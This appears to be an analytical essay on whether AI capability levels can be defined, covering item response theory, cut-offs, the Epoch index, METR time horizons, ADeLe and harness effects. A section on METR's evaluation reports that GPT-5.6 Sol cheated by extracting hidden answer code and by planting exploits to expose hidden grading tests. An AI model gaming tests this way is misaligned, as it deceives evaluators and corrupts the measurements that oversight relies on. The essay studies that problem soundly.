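These examples show that people can have one of these abilities without another, but they don't show that an AI can. A taxi driver without a doctorate still has a great deal of common sense, memory and social skill, and an AI that lacks these might need strong reasoning to make up for them.

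Some people who shared the critics' doubts replied that certain levels are closely linked. A system that can act independently for long periods can probably also coordinate many copies of itself, so Organizations might follow soon after Agents. Innovators might follow Reasoners for a similar reason. Another reply was that hard reasoning already requires many of the skills a good agent needs, such as noticing when an approach has failed and trying another, so Reasoners and Agents could arrive together.

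If these replies are right, the scheme has fewer independent abilities than levels, but the order of the levels is still in doubt. Reasoners and Innovators would form one short ladder and Agents and Organizations another, and a company could be high on one and low on the other. If reasoning and agency arrive together, Reasoners and Agents are a single level, and numbering them 2 and 3 implies a step that doesn't exist.

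### The reply from a general factor

Defenders of a single scale can answer that these mismatches are minor exceptions to a broad pattern. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores and explained it with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that raises performance on all the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that a variety of AI abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. On this account, we can still say how able a model with a jagged profile is overall, just as we can for a bright student who is bad at French.

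Researchers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying quantities that account for the correlations between tests. In AI models, they sometimes find more than one. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2023 analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A 2025 analysis of 60 models on 44 tasks identified eight core skills. Either result could be compatible with a general factor if the skills are correlated across models, as they are across people.

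Huang and colleagues' results offer more direct support. They used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variation in a set of scores. On their nine measures of emotional support, this total captured 71% of the variation, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the measures were unrelated. Some of the agreement among the measures may come from the judges, since a judge who likes a conversation may score it highly on everything.

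Yet the predicted order of three behaviours failed in the same study. The two results are compatible because a correlation shows whether systems that do better on one test also do better on another, while a cumulative order specifies which test a system will pass first. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, vocabulary and running speed correlate because both increase with age, but this doesn't show whether a child will learn a thousand words before she can run 100 metres in 20 seconds.

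The mismatch also works in the other direction. van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, invented a survey of 100 people and six political activities. Fifty of them voted for sheriff, slightly fewer voted in two other elections, and only a handful went to party meetings, campaigned or ran for office. Everyone who did a rarer activity also did all the more common ones, so the coefficient of reproducibility is exactly 1. But a principal component analysis splits the activities into two groups, voting and party politics, and the largest component accounts for only 56% of the variation. The order is perfect, although the general factor looks weaker than the one in Huang and colleagues' data. (Yes-or-no answers and scores out of ten behave differently in such an analysis, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.)

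Suppose, in the best case for a single scale, that one ability $\theta$ explains all of a system's results. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, often gives the probability of success on test $i$ as

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta-\delta_i)}}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply success rises with ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, $\alpha$ is the same for every test, and all systems find the same tests harder. If $\alpha$ varies, van Schuur explains, the curves for different tests cross, and the order of difficulty is no longer the same for everyone.

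For example, let Test X have $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0$, and Test Y have $\alpha=3$ and $\delta=0.5$. A weak system with $\theta=0$ succeeds on 50% of X and 18% of Y. A strong system with $\theta=1.5$ succeeds on 82% of X and 95% of Y. Scores on both tests rise with the same ability, so they will correlate strongly, but Y is harder for the weak system and X is harder for the strong one. If the pass mark on both tests is 50%, improving systems pass X first, but if it is 90%, they pass Y first. A single ability guarantees that the systems can be ranked, but the order in which they pass the tests still depends on the pass marks.

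Real systems are unlikely to fit even this model exactly. If a single ability determined every score, two systems would swap places between tests only by chance or because the test conditions differed. A strong general factor makes such swaps rare between systems that are far apart, such as GPT-4 and Astra. Between close rivals, a small difference in general ability can easily matter less than one developer's extra work on mathematics or another's on games. An evaluator could therefore confidently place GPT-4 well below Astra using a general score, yet be unable to say which of two closely matched new models has the abilities of the next level.

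## The view that levels are agreed cut-offs on a continuous scale

On the third view of capability levels, a scheme of levels needs only a general score, which can distinguish GPT-4 from Astra without showing which abilities either model has. Evaluators measure ability on a continuous scale, choose points on it, and agree to treat each point as the start of a level. They don't have to find a break in ability at those points.

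The chess title of grandmaster is a level of this kind. FIDE, the international chess federation, awards it to players who reach a rating of 2500 and perform well enough in strong tournaments. People chose the 2500 cut-off, and nothing special happens to a player's game there. The rating system predicts that a player rated 2501 will score 50.3% against one rated 2499, so the two are practically equal. The title is still informative, because a player rated 2500 should score about 76% against one rated 2300.

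The OECD does something similar in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. It reports mathematics results on a continuous scale and divides the scale into proficiency levels, most about 62 points wide. Level 2 begins at about 420 points, and the OECD treats it as a baseline that every pupil should reach. A pupil with 419 points knows about as much mathematics as one with 421, but a government that wants to count the pupils who need help has to choose a cut-off.

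A cut-off can be conventional and still be precise. For example, a country could have set its voting age at 17 or 19 instead of 18, but officials can apply the rule to anyone with a birth certificate. The word "heap", by contrast, is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, and the word's meaning doesn't settle where a heap ends. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. People can still use a vague everyday word without trouble once they fix a rule for their purpose. If a builder's merchant defines a heap as one cubic metre, the driver knows how much sand to load.

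On this view, levels need a stated rule, but the exact cut-offs can be set by agreement. "Competent AGI" can begin at the 50th percentile rather than the 55th without this being a defect. However, Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most", and OpenAI doesn't explain how many systems are "many", which are defects on this view. The third view therefore supports the idea of levels more strongly than it supports the existing schemes, several of which lack a stated rule.

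A cut-off needs a purpose as well as a rule, because without a purpose there is no reason to set it at 420 rather than 430. A level with both has definite membership and a fixed place in an order. It may still lack internal unity and a real break from the level below, so it can be a good level without being a stage.

### How item response theory builds a scale

Item response theory supplies the kind of scale that such cut-offs need. Its two-parameter formula, which appeared in the previous section with different letters, is usually written

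$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is difficulty and $a$, the discrimination, is how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is 50%.

Suppose a level begins at $\theta=1$, and a typical question for the level has $b=1$ and $a=1.5$. A system that improves from 0.8 to 1.2 enters the level, but its chance of answering such a question correctly rises only from 43% to 57%. An earlier improvement from 0.4 to 0.8 would have raised that chance from 29% to 43%, almost as large a gain, without changing the system's level.

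The formula can also describe a real break. If $a$ were 15, the step from 0.8 to 1.2 would raise success from 5% to 95%. Evaluators can estimate $a$ from results, so the choice between the first view and the third is partly empirical. If many tasks had a high $a$ and nearly the same difficulty, a cut-off at that difficulty would be more than a convention.

Nobody observes $\theta$ directly, so evaluators estimate it by finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The results can differ from those of counting correct answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, identify this counting method with an older approach called classical test theory.

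For example, suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but one has discrimination $a=0.5$ and the other $a=2$. System A gets only the first right and System B only the second. Both score 50%, but the most probable ability is about −0.86 for A and 0.86 for B, because success on the more discriminating question is better evidence of ability. If a level begins at 0, only B has reached it. Jo and Wilson found a related effect in a small Qwen model, which was equally accurate on two language tasks but had a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions.

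### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this formula to whole benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have often been tested on different ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method to put these models on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In their version, $\theta$ is a model's capability, $b$ is a benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. For example, an old model tested on an easy benchmark can be compared with a new model tested on a hard one if a middling model was tested on both.

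The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving every capability and difficulty while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the WinoGrande benchmark at difficulty 0 with a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" but says comparisons between models are meaningful.

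Comparisons like this don't need levels. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index in *Frontier Lag* to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, a gap about 1.3 times as wide as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Sorting the models into levels would have lost some of that information. Someone with a good scale needs a cut-off only to make a yes-or-no decision.

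The index mainly assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but assume it for simplicity. Their predictions are fairly good on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A level set to start at such a benchmark's estimated difficulty might move down as more results came in.

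METR's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The underlying curve has the same form as the others. If a task takes a skilled person time $t$ and the system's horizon is $h$, then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

The logarithm of the time horizon represents ability, and the logarithm of the task's length represents difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from AI models' scores. A time horizon therefore has a unit, such as minutes, that doesn't depend on which other models are in the data.

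The time horizon measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. Copying out a long table and finding a subtle mistake in a proof might each take a person an hour, yet an AI system might do the first easily and be unable to do the second. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. If $\beta=1$, a system with a horizon of one hour at 50% success has a horizon of only 15 minutes at 80%.

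Levels that are evenly spaced on one scale may also be unevenly spaced on the other. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on its index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Levels starting at 140, 145 and 150 would be evenly spaced on the index, but if the first corresponded to a time horizon of one hour, the others would correspond to about two and four hours. Epoch AI says that equal gains on its index are in theory equally impressive, but that other things people care about need not change linearly with the score.

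### Setting the cut-off

Educational testers usually set cut-offs by asking experts. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If an expert's estimates for five questions are 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%, the borderline candidate should get 3.1 of them right on average. The testers then average this figure across the experts to get the pass mark.

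In the bookmark method, testers order the questions by difficulty, often using item response theory. Each judge reads from the easiest upwards and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate would no longer have a fixed chance, often two in three, of answering correctly. The cut-off is the ability at which a candidate has exactly that chance on the bookmarked question. The chance chosen can change the cut-off considerably. For a question with difficulty $b=1$ and discrimination $a=1.5$, a two-in-three chance requires an ability of 1.46, while an even chance requires only 1.

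Both methods would be harder to use for AI. Teachers judging a school examination have met many borderline pupils, but someone judging a test for "Competent AGI" would have to imagine a borderline system. They would probably picture a mediocre person, who does well on the questions people find easy and badly on the rest. Such a system may not exist, because AI systems have jagged profiles. The bookmark method would be harder still, because it needs a single order of questions, from easy to hard, that holds for every system near the cut-off.

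The security company Irregular uses measured success rates instead of imagining a borderline system. Its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method in which evaluators sort their tests by difficulty, run each test several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty level. They then find the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate they chose beforehand, such as 10%.

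Suppose a system succeeds on 99% of attempts at difficulty 1, then 90%, 50%, 10% and 1% at difficulties 2 to 5. It is at Level 3 if the required success rate is 50% and at Level 4 if the required rate is 10%. The right rate depends on what the level is used for, so neither level is the single correct answer.

Irregular concedes that the single number loses information but says that people often need one to make decisions. It also treats a system's capability level as separate from the risk it poses. To get from level to risk, evaluators describe a threat and the combinations of capabilities that would make it possible, and this description gives a cut-off its purpose. For example, a system that can only write targeted phishing emails poses little risk of running an autonomous attack on a large company's network. If it can also break into machines and move between them, even at a basic level,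 the risk is much greater.

The method still depends on someone grading the tests by difficulty. If the grades reflect what people find hard, a system might succeed more often at difficulty 4 than at difficulty 3. Its curve could then cross the 10% line more than once, and the rule would not give a single level.

### Systems close to a cut-off

A precise rule can still give an uncertain result because test scores contain error. Suppose a level begins at 1.0, and a system's estimated ability is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the evaluators have no other information, an evaluator who reports that the system has reached the level has about a 37% chance of being wrong.

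More testing helps only slowly. Halving the standard error usually takes four times as many questions, and even then, if the estimate stayed at 1.1, the chance would rise only to about 75%.

The best models often have very similar scores. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71 on its index, with a range from 158.95 to 164.88, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.48, with a range from 159.33 to 165.76. If a level began at 162, only Claude Fable 5's central estimate would reach it. But if these are the usual 90% or 95% ranges, the chance that its true score is above 162 is about 60%, and the chance for GPT-5.5 Pro is a little over 40%. Giving the two models different levels would make them seem much further apart than the evidence does.

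Educational testers have long estimated how many candidates a test puts on the wrong side of a cut-off. The overall error rate can look reassuringly low because most candidates score far from the cut-off. That rate would be less useful for AI, where a rating often concerns a few leading systems with similar scores. Evaluators could instead state the chance that each system is above the cut-off.

They would also have to say how much certainty a rating requires. With the same cut-off of 1.0 and standard error of 0.3, an evaluator who demands 95% confidence that a system is above the cut-off will give the higher rating only if the estimate is at least 1.49. A developer who gives the higher rating as a precaution, unless there is 95% confidence that the system is below the cut-off, will start giving it at 0.51. Both use the official cut-off of 1.0, but they start giving the higher rating at estimates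 almost a full unit apart because they place the burden of proof differently.

### ADeLe's attempt to give levels a content

Users can't tell from a system's position on a scale which tasks it can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to provide this information in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They grade tasks on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A story about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away may be at Level 4 for understanding minds and Level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

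A written rubric describes each level from 0 to "5 or above" and gives examples. To make a given level comparable across demands, Zhou and colleagues tie it to how many people could succeed. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ can solve a task at level $l$, which is one in 100 at Level 3 and one in 1,000 at Level 4. The levels are cut-offs on a scale of how rare success is, with success ten times rarer at each level than at the one below.

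They used GPT-4o to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. To find a model's ability on one demand, they took the questions on which no other demand had a higher level, plotted the success rate at each level, and found the point where a fitted curve crossed 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its chance of success is therefore about even at 4.3, higher on easier questions and lower on harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that it can do everything up to Level 4.

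An ability of this sort is more stable than an average score. Llama got 62% of those natural science questions right. According to Zhou and colleagues, repeating the Level 5 questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models to the study would not change that ability either.

The 18 abilities form a profile that can explain particular failures. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second demand is too low.

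Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the demand levels predict which questions a model will get right. They measured each predictor by the chance that it scores a question the model solved higher than one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows averages for the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Predictor based on | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
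|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the questions' words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand levels is largest on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the grades capture something about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but much weaker evidence for where the boundaries between levels lie, because the predictor did not use the 50% points. It learned freely from all the grades, along with a measure of how easy each question is to guess. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the dimensions predict about as well as the full set, so much of a profile of 18 abilities may be redundant.

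GPT-4o's grades agreed fairly well with a consensus of human raters, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. But the five raters were among the paper's authors, and outsiders who know the rubrics less well might agree less. Some questions were also beyond the raters' expertise.

The scale's upper end is a more serious problem. The battery has few questions at Level 5 or above, and some models from 2024 already had estimated abilities beyond 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10 and above. By their rule of thumb, one person in a billion could solve a Level 10 task and one in ten billion could solve a Level 11 task, but fewer than ten billion people are alive. Evaluators would need another way to define levels for tasks that nobody can do, and those tasks may involve the abilities that most concern developers.

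### Faults that a cut-off inherits

The meaning of a fixed cut-off changes if its scale changes. The ADeLe Team, which has an interest in promoting its own method, objects that values on the Epoch index depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and these change every few months. Epoch AI accepts that it may revisit the two values that anchor the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If a law set a level at 155 and Epoch AI then raised only GPT-5's value, to 160, a score of 155 would correspond to about 147 on the old scale. GPT-5 would then reach the level even though neither the model nor the law had changed.

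Lawmakers could avoid this problem by naming a fixed version of the index or by defining the level relative to particular models. Chess ratings have a milder form of the problem. They compare players with others of the same period, so a rating of 2500 may not mean the same strength in every decade.

The choice of benchmarks can stretch the scale, and it can also change where models fall on it relative to each other. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly double the weight, even though the questions would be the same. If that benchmark tested coding, models that are good at coding would rise relative to the others, and some might cross a cut-off. The ADeLe Team argues that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claim. It analysed 14 benchmarks against a demanding standard, which was to measure a claimed ability properly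 without also measuring others. Nine didn't meet it for any of the abilities they were claimed to measure. The team also sees METR's time horizon as close to just one of ADeLe's 18 demands, the one for how long a task takes, and argues that a single dimension explains too little.

Errors in AI tests are also less random than the usual statistics assume. A pupil's careless mistakes tend to cancel out over a long examination, but Jo and Wilson argue that an AI system's errors often depend on the wording of the questions, the settings used to generate answers, or the surrounding context. If the format of a test consistently lowers a system's measured ability by 0.3, more questions in the same format will make evaluators more confident in an estimate that is 0.3 too low. The 63% in the earlier example accounts only for random error.

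Jo and Wilson also make a deeper objection, that a score is evidence of a capability only if one has a theory of what the capability is. A continuous scale already assumes one such theory. Other theories from educational testing start from separate skills that a test-taker has either mastered or not. Answering $3+4-1$ takes both addition and subtraction, so someone who has mastered only addition will normally fail unless they guess correctly. If AI abilities were like this, a smooth scale would summarize many small steps, and a cut-off could group together systems with quite different skills.

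They showed that the choice matters by analysing the answers of seven small open models in several ways. One theory linked a film recommendation task to social reasoning, so models that did badly on it got low marks for that skill. Under another theory, the task also required world knowledge, so more of the failures counted as a lack of knowledge and the same answers earned markedly higher marks for social reasoning. If a cut-off fell between the two sets of marks, a model would reach the level under one theory and miss it under the other.

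Jo and Wilson don't claim that any one theory is best. They recommend that evaluators state which one they use and, where possible, check whether their conclusions hold under others. If a system is above a cut-off on every plausible theory, the rating rests mainly on its performance. If not, the evaluators have to defend their theory as well as their choice of cut-off.

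## Whether different tests give the same system the same level

Jo and Wilson's advice to check a rating against every plausible theory also applies to the choice of test. If two careful evaluators test the same model in different but defensible ways, and only one finds that it has reached a level, the level does not yet have a definite rule for which models qualify.

Evaluators can disagree like this because their measurements are imprecise or because they are using the same name for different quantities. If two people measure a table and get 149 cm and 151 cm, a better tape measure should bring their answers together. But if they disagree about which of two cities is bigger because one compares populations and the other compares areas, better measurements won't help.

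For AI tests, let $\theta_c$ be the result that unlimited, faultless testing would give if evaluators made the choice $c$, such as using a particular harness. A real test gives

$$\hat{\theta}_c = \theta_c + e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the error. Better testing reduces $e_c$ but does nothing to close a gap between $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, the true results under two different choices. If a level begins at $T$, a system clearly belongs to it when $\theta_c \ge T$ under every choice that the level's definition permits. If $\theta_c$ is above $T$ under some permitted choices and below it under others, someone has to add the missing choice to the definition.

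### The harness

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and a system's score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, when OpenAI released the system on 3 September 2026.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses "compaction", which summarises a long history so the model can keep working. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

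| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores are the best from each harness, and they come from different reasoning effort settings. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Effort greatly affects the score in the Standard harness but has almost no effect in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

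Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The company found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

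OpenAI concluded that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize concluded that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's own tools for managing context. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

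If a capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up well, 99.9% is the better measure of Astra's ability to play these games. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7% score, is better for comparing developers. The two scores measure different things, so running more games would leave them about as far apart as before. Anyone who bases a level on ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to say which score they used. For instance, ARC Prize's finding that Astra matches or beats people at using few actions comes from the Provider Adapter.

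Comparing scores across the two harnesses causes confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although a footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. TNW repeated the comparison and later corrected it. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

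Astra would reach some levels with either harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. If a level began at the average human score, and the estimate held for the games on which ARC Prize tested Astra, Astra's best score with either harness would reach it. If the level began at 90%, Astra would reach it only with the Provider Adapter.

Other tests depend less on the harness. In February, METR (2026) compared its default harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming with their models. Neither product gave a longer time horizon for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A custom harness probably helps most when the plain one leaves out something the model learned to rely on in training, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness left out Sol's earlier reasoning.

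### How evaluators count cheating

Evaluators who agree on the harness and the tasks still have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work.

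METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if evaluators discard the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If it had cheated in all ten, its success rate would be 0% under the first rule, undefined under the second and 100% under the third.

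Something like this happened with Sol. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that confidence interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The figure of over 270 hours is also far above 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's tasks can measure reliably according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but the 11.3-hour result this produced depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

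Sol's rank among other models depends on how cheating is scored. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of both.

The three calculations partly measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol can get the grading program to accept its work, honestly or not. Counting it as failure measures how often Sol completes the task as intended, which depends on its tendencies as well as its ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Discarding the attempts where Sol cheated is meant to isolate honest ability, but if Sol cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, the remaining attempts will overstate that ability.

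For a level that concerns skill at software work, the quantity to measure is how well Sol does when it is really trying to solve the task. METR could measure this more accurately by closing the loopholes and rewriting the instructions. The spread from 11.3 to over 270 hours is then mostly a failure of measurement. But for a cybersecurity threshold, breaking into the grading program may itself indicate the ability that evaluators want to detect.

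METR could still judge whether Sol had reached a level without a reliable horizon. It believed, based on other test scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, so it concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. A wide range of results matters less when all the plausible values are on one side of the cut-off.

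### The required success rate

METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had recorded. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Whether Opus 4.5 was a clear advance on its predecessors therefore depended on the success rate used.

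Both figures come from the success curve described in the previous section. On that curve, the 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times the 80% horizon, where $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was almost 11, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.58. A model with the same 50% horizon and a $\beta$ of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. Opus 4.5's curve was unusually flat because the model did surprisingly well on long tasks and failed some short ones.

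METR has since changed its tasks and corrected its calculations. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the newer estimates:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

If a level required a horizon of eight hours at 50% success, Opus 4.6 would be the only one of the three to reach it. If it required one hour at 80% success, GPT-5.2 would reach it too. The two results are compatible, because a model can succeed at half of the eight-hour tasks and four-fifths of the one-hour tasks. Stating the success rate makes the requirement unambiguous, but measurement error can still leave a model's level in doubt. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 at 80% success runs from 27 to 170 minutes, so it is uncertain whether the model would meet the one-hour standard.

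A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore find GPT-5 completely reliable or useless for work of this length, depending on which of these tasks its own work resembled.

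Someone who needs dependable work might want a level based on 99% success. METR says this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would make the result much more sensitive to broken tasks. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system would score only 98%.

### The tasks in the test

Some changes to a test only remove mistakes. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Suppose a model had originally scored 25 out of 50, or 50%. If it had solved 5 of the corrected problems but been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, and had earned no points on the removed problems, its new score would be 30 out of 43, or about 70%. The model would pass a 60% cut-off without having changed. The new score is a more accurate measure of what the test was meant to assess.

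METR (2026) made a change in January that is harder to classify. It expanded its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and it revised 53 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly graded. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. If a level began at three hours, GPT-5 would have reached it because of the new tasks.

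Some of this change is probably due to chance, since the original 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes and included the new estimate. But METR also thinks the new tasks likely have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. It accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in order to get a better test. More tasks of the same kind could reduce the chance error, but METR would still have to decide which kind of work the test should represent.

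Time horizons also depend on how long METR thinks each task takes a person. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

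Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of how to measure the time a person takes. METR averages the times of people who finish a task and leaves out those who fail. Suppose two experts finish in two and four hours and a third gives up after eight. METR's average, a geometric mean, would be about 2.8 hours, but the third attempt suggests that a typical expert would need longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points to an effect in the other direction, which is that its testers lack background knowledge of each task and so probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project.

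The kind of work affects a system's time horizon more than any of these corrections do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. METR expects a system's horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system could have a horizon of ten hours on one kind of work and one minute on another. It would have a separate horizon for each kind of work, and any average would depend on how much weight each kind gets, so testers could not arrive at a single horizon by measuring more accurately.

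METR began to test more of this variety in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A level based on coding tasks could therefore be accurate about coding and still mislead someone who wants to know whether a system can direct research.

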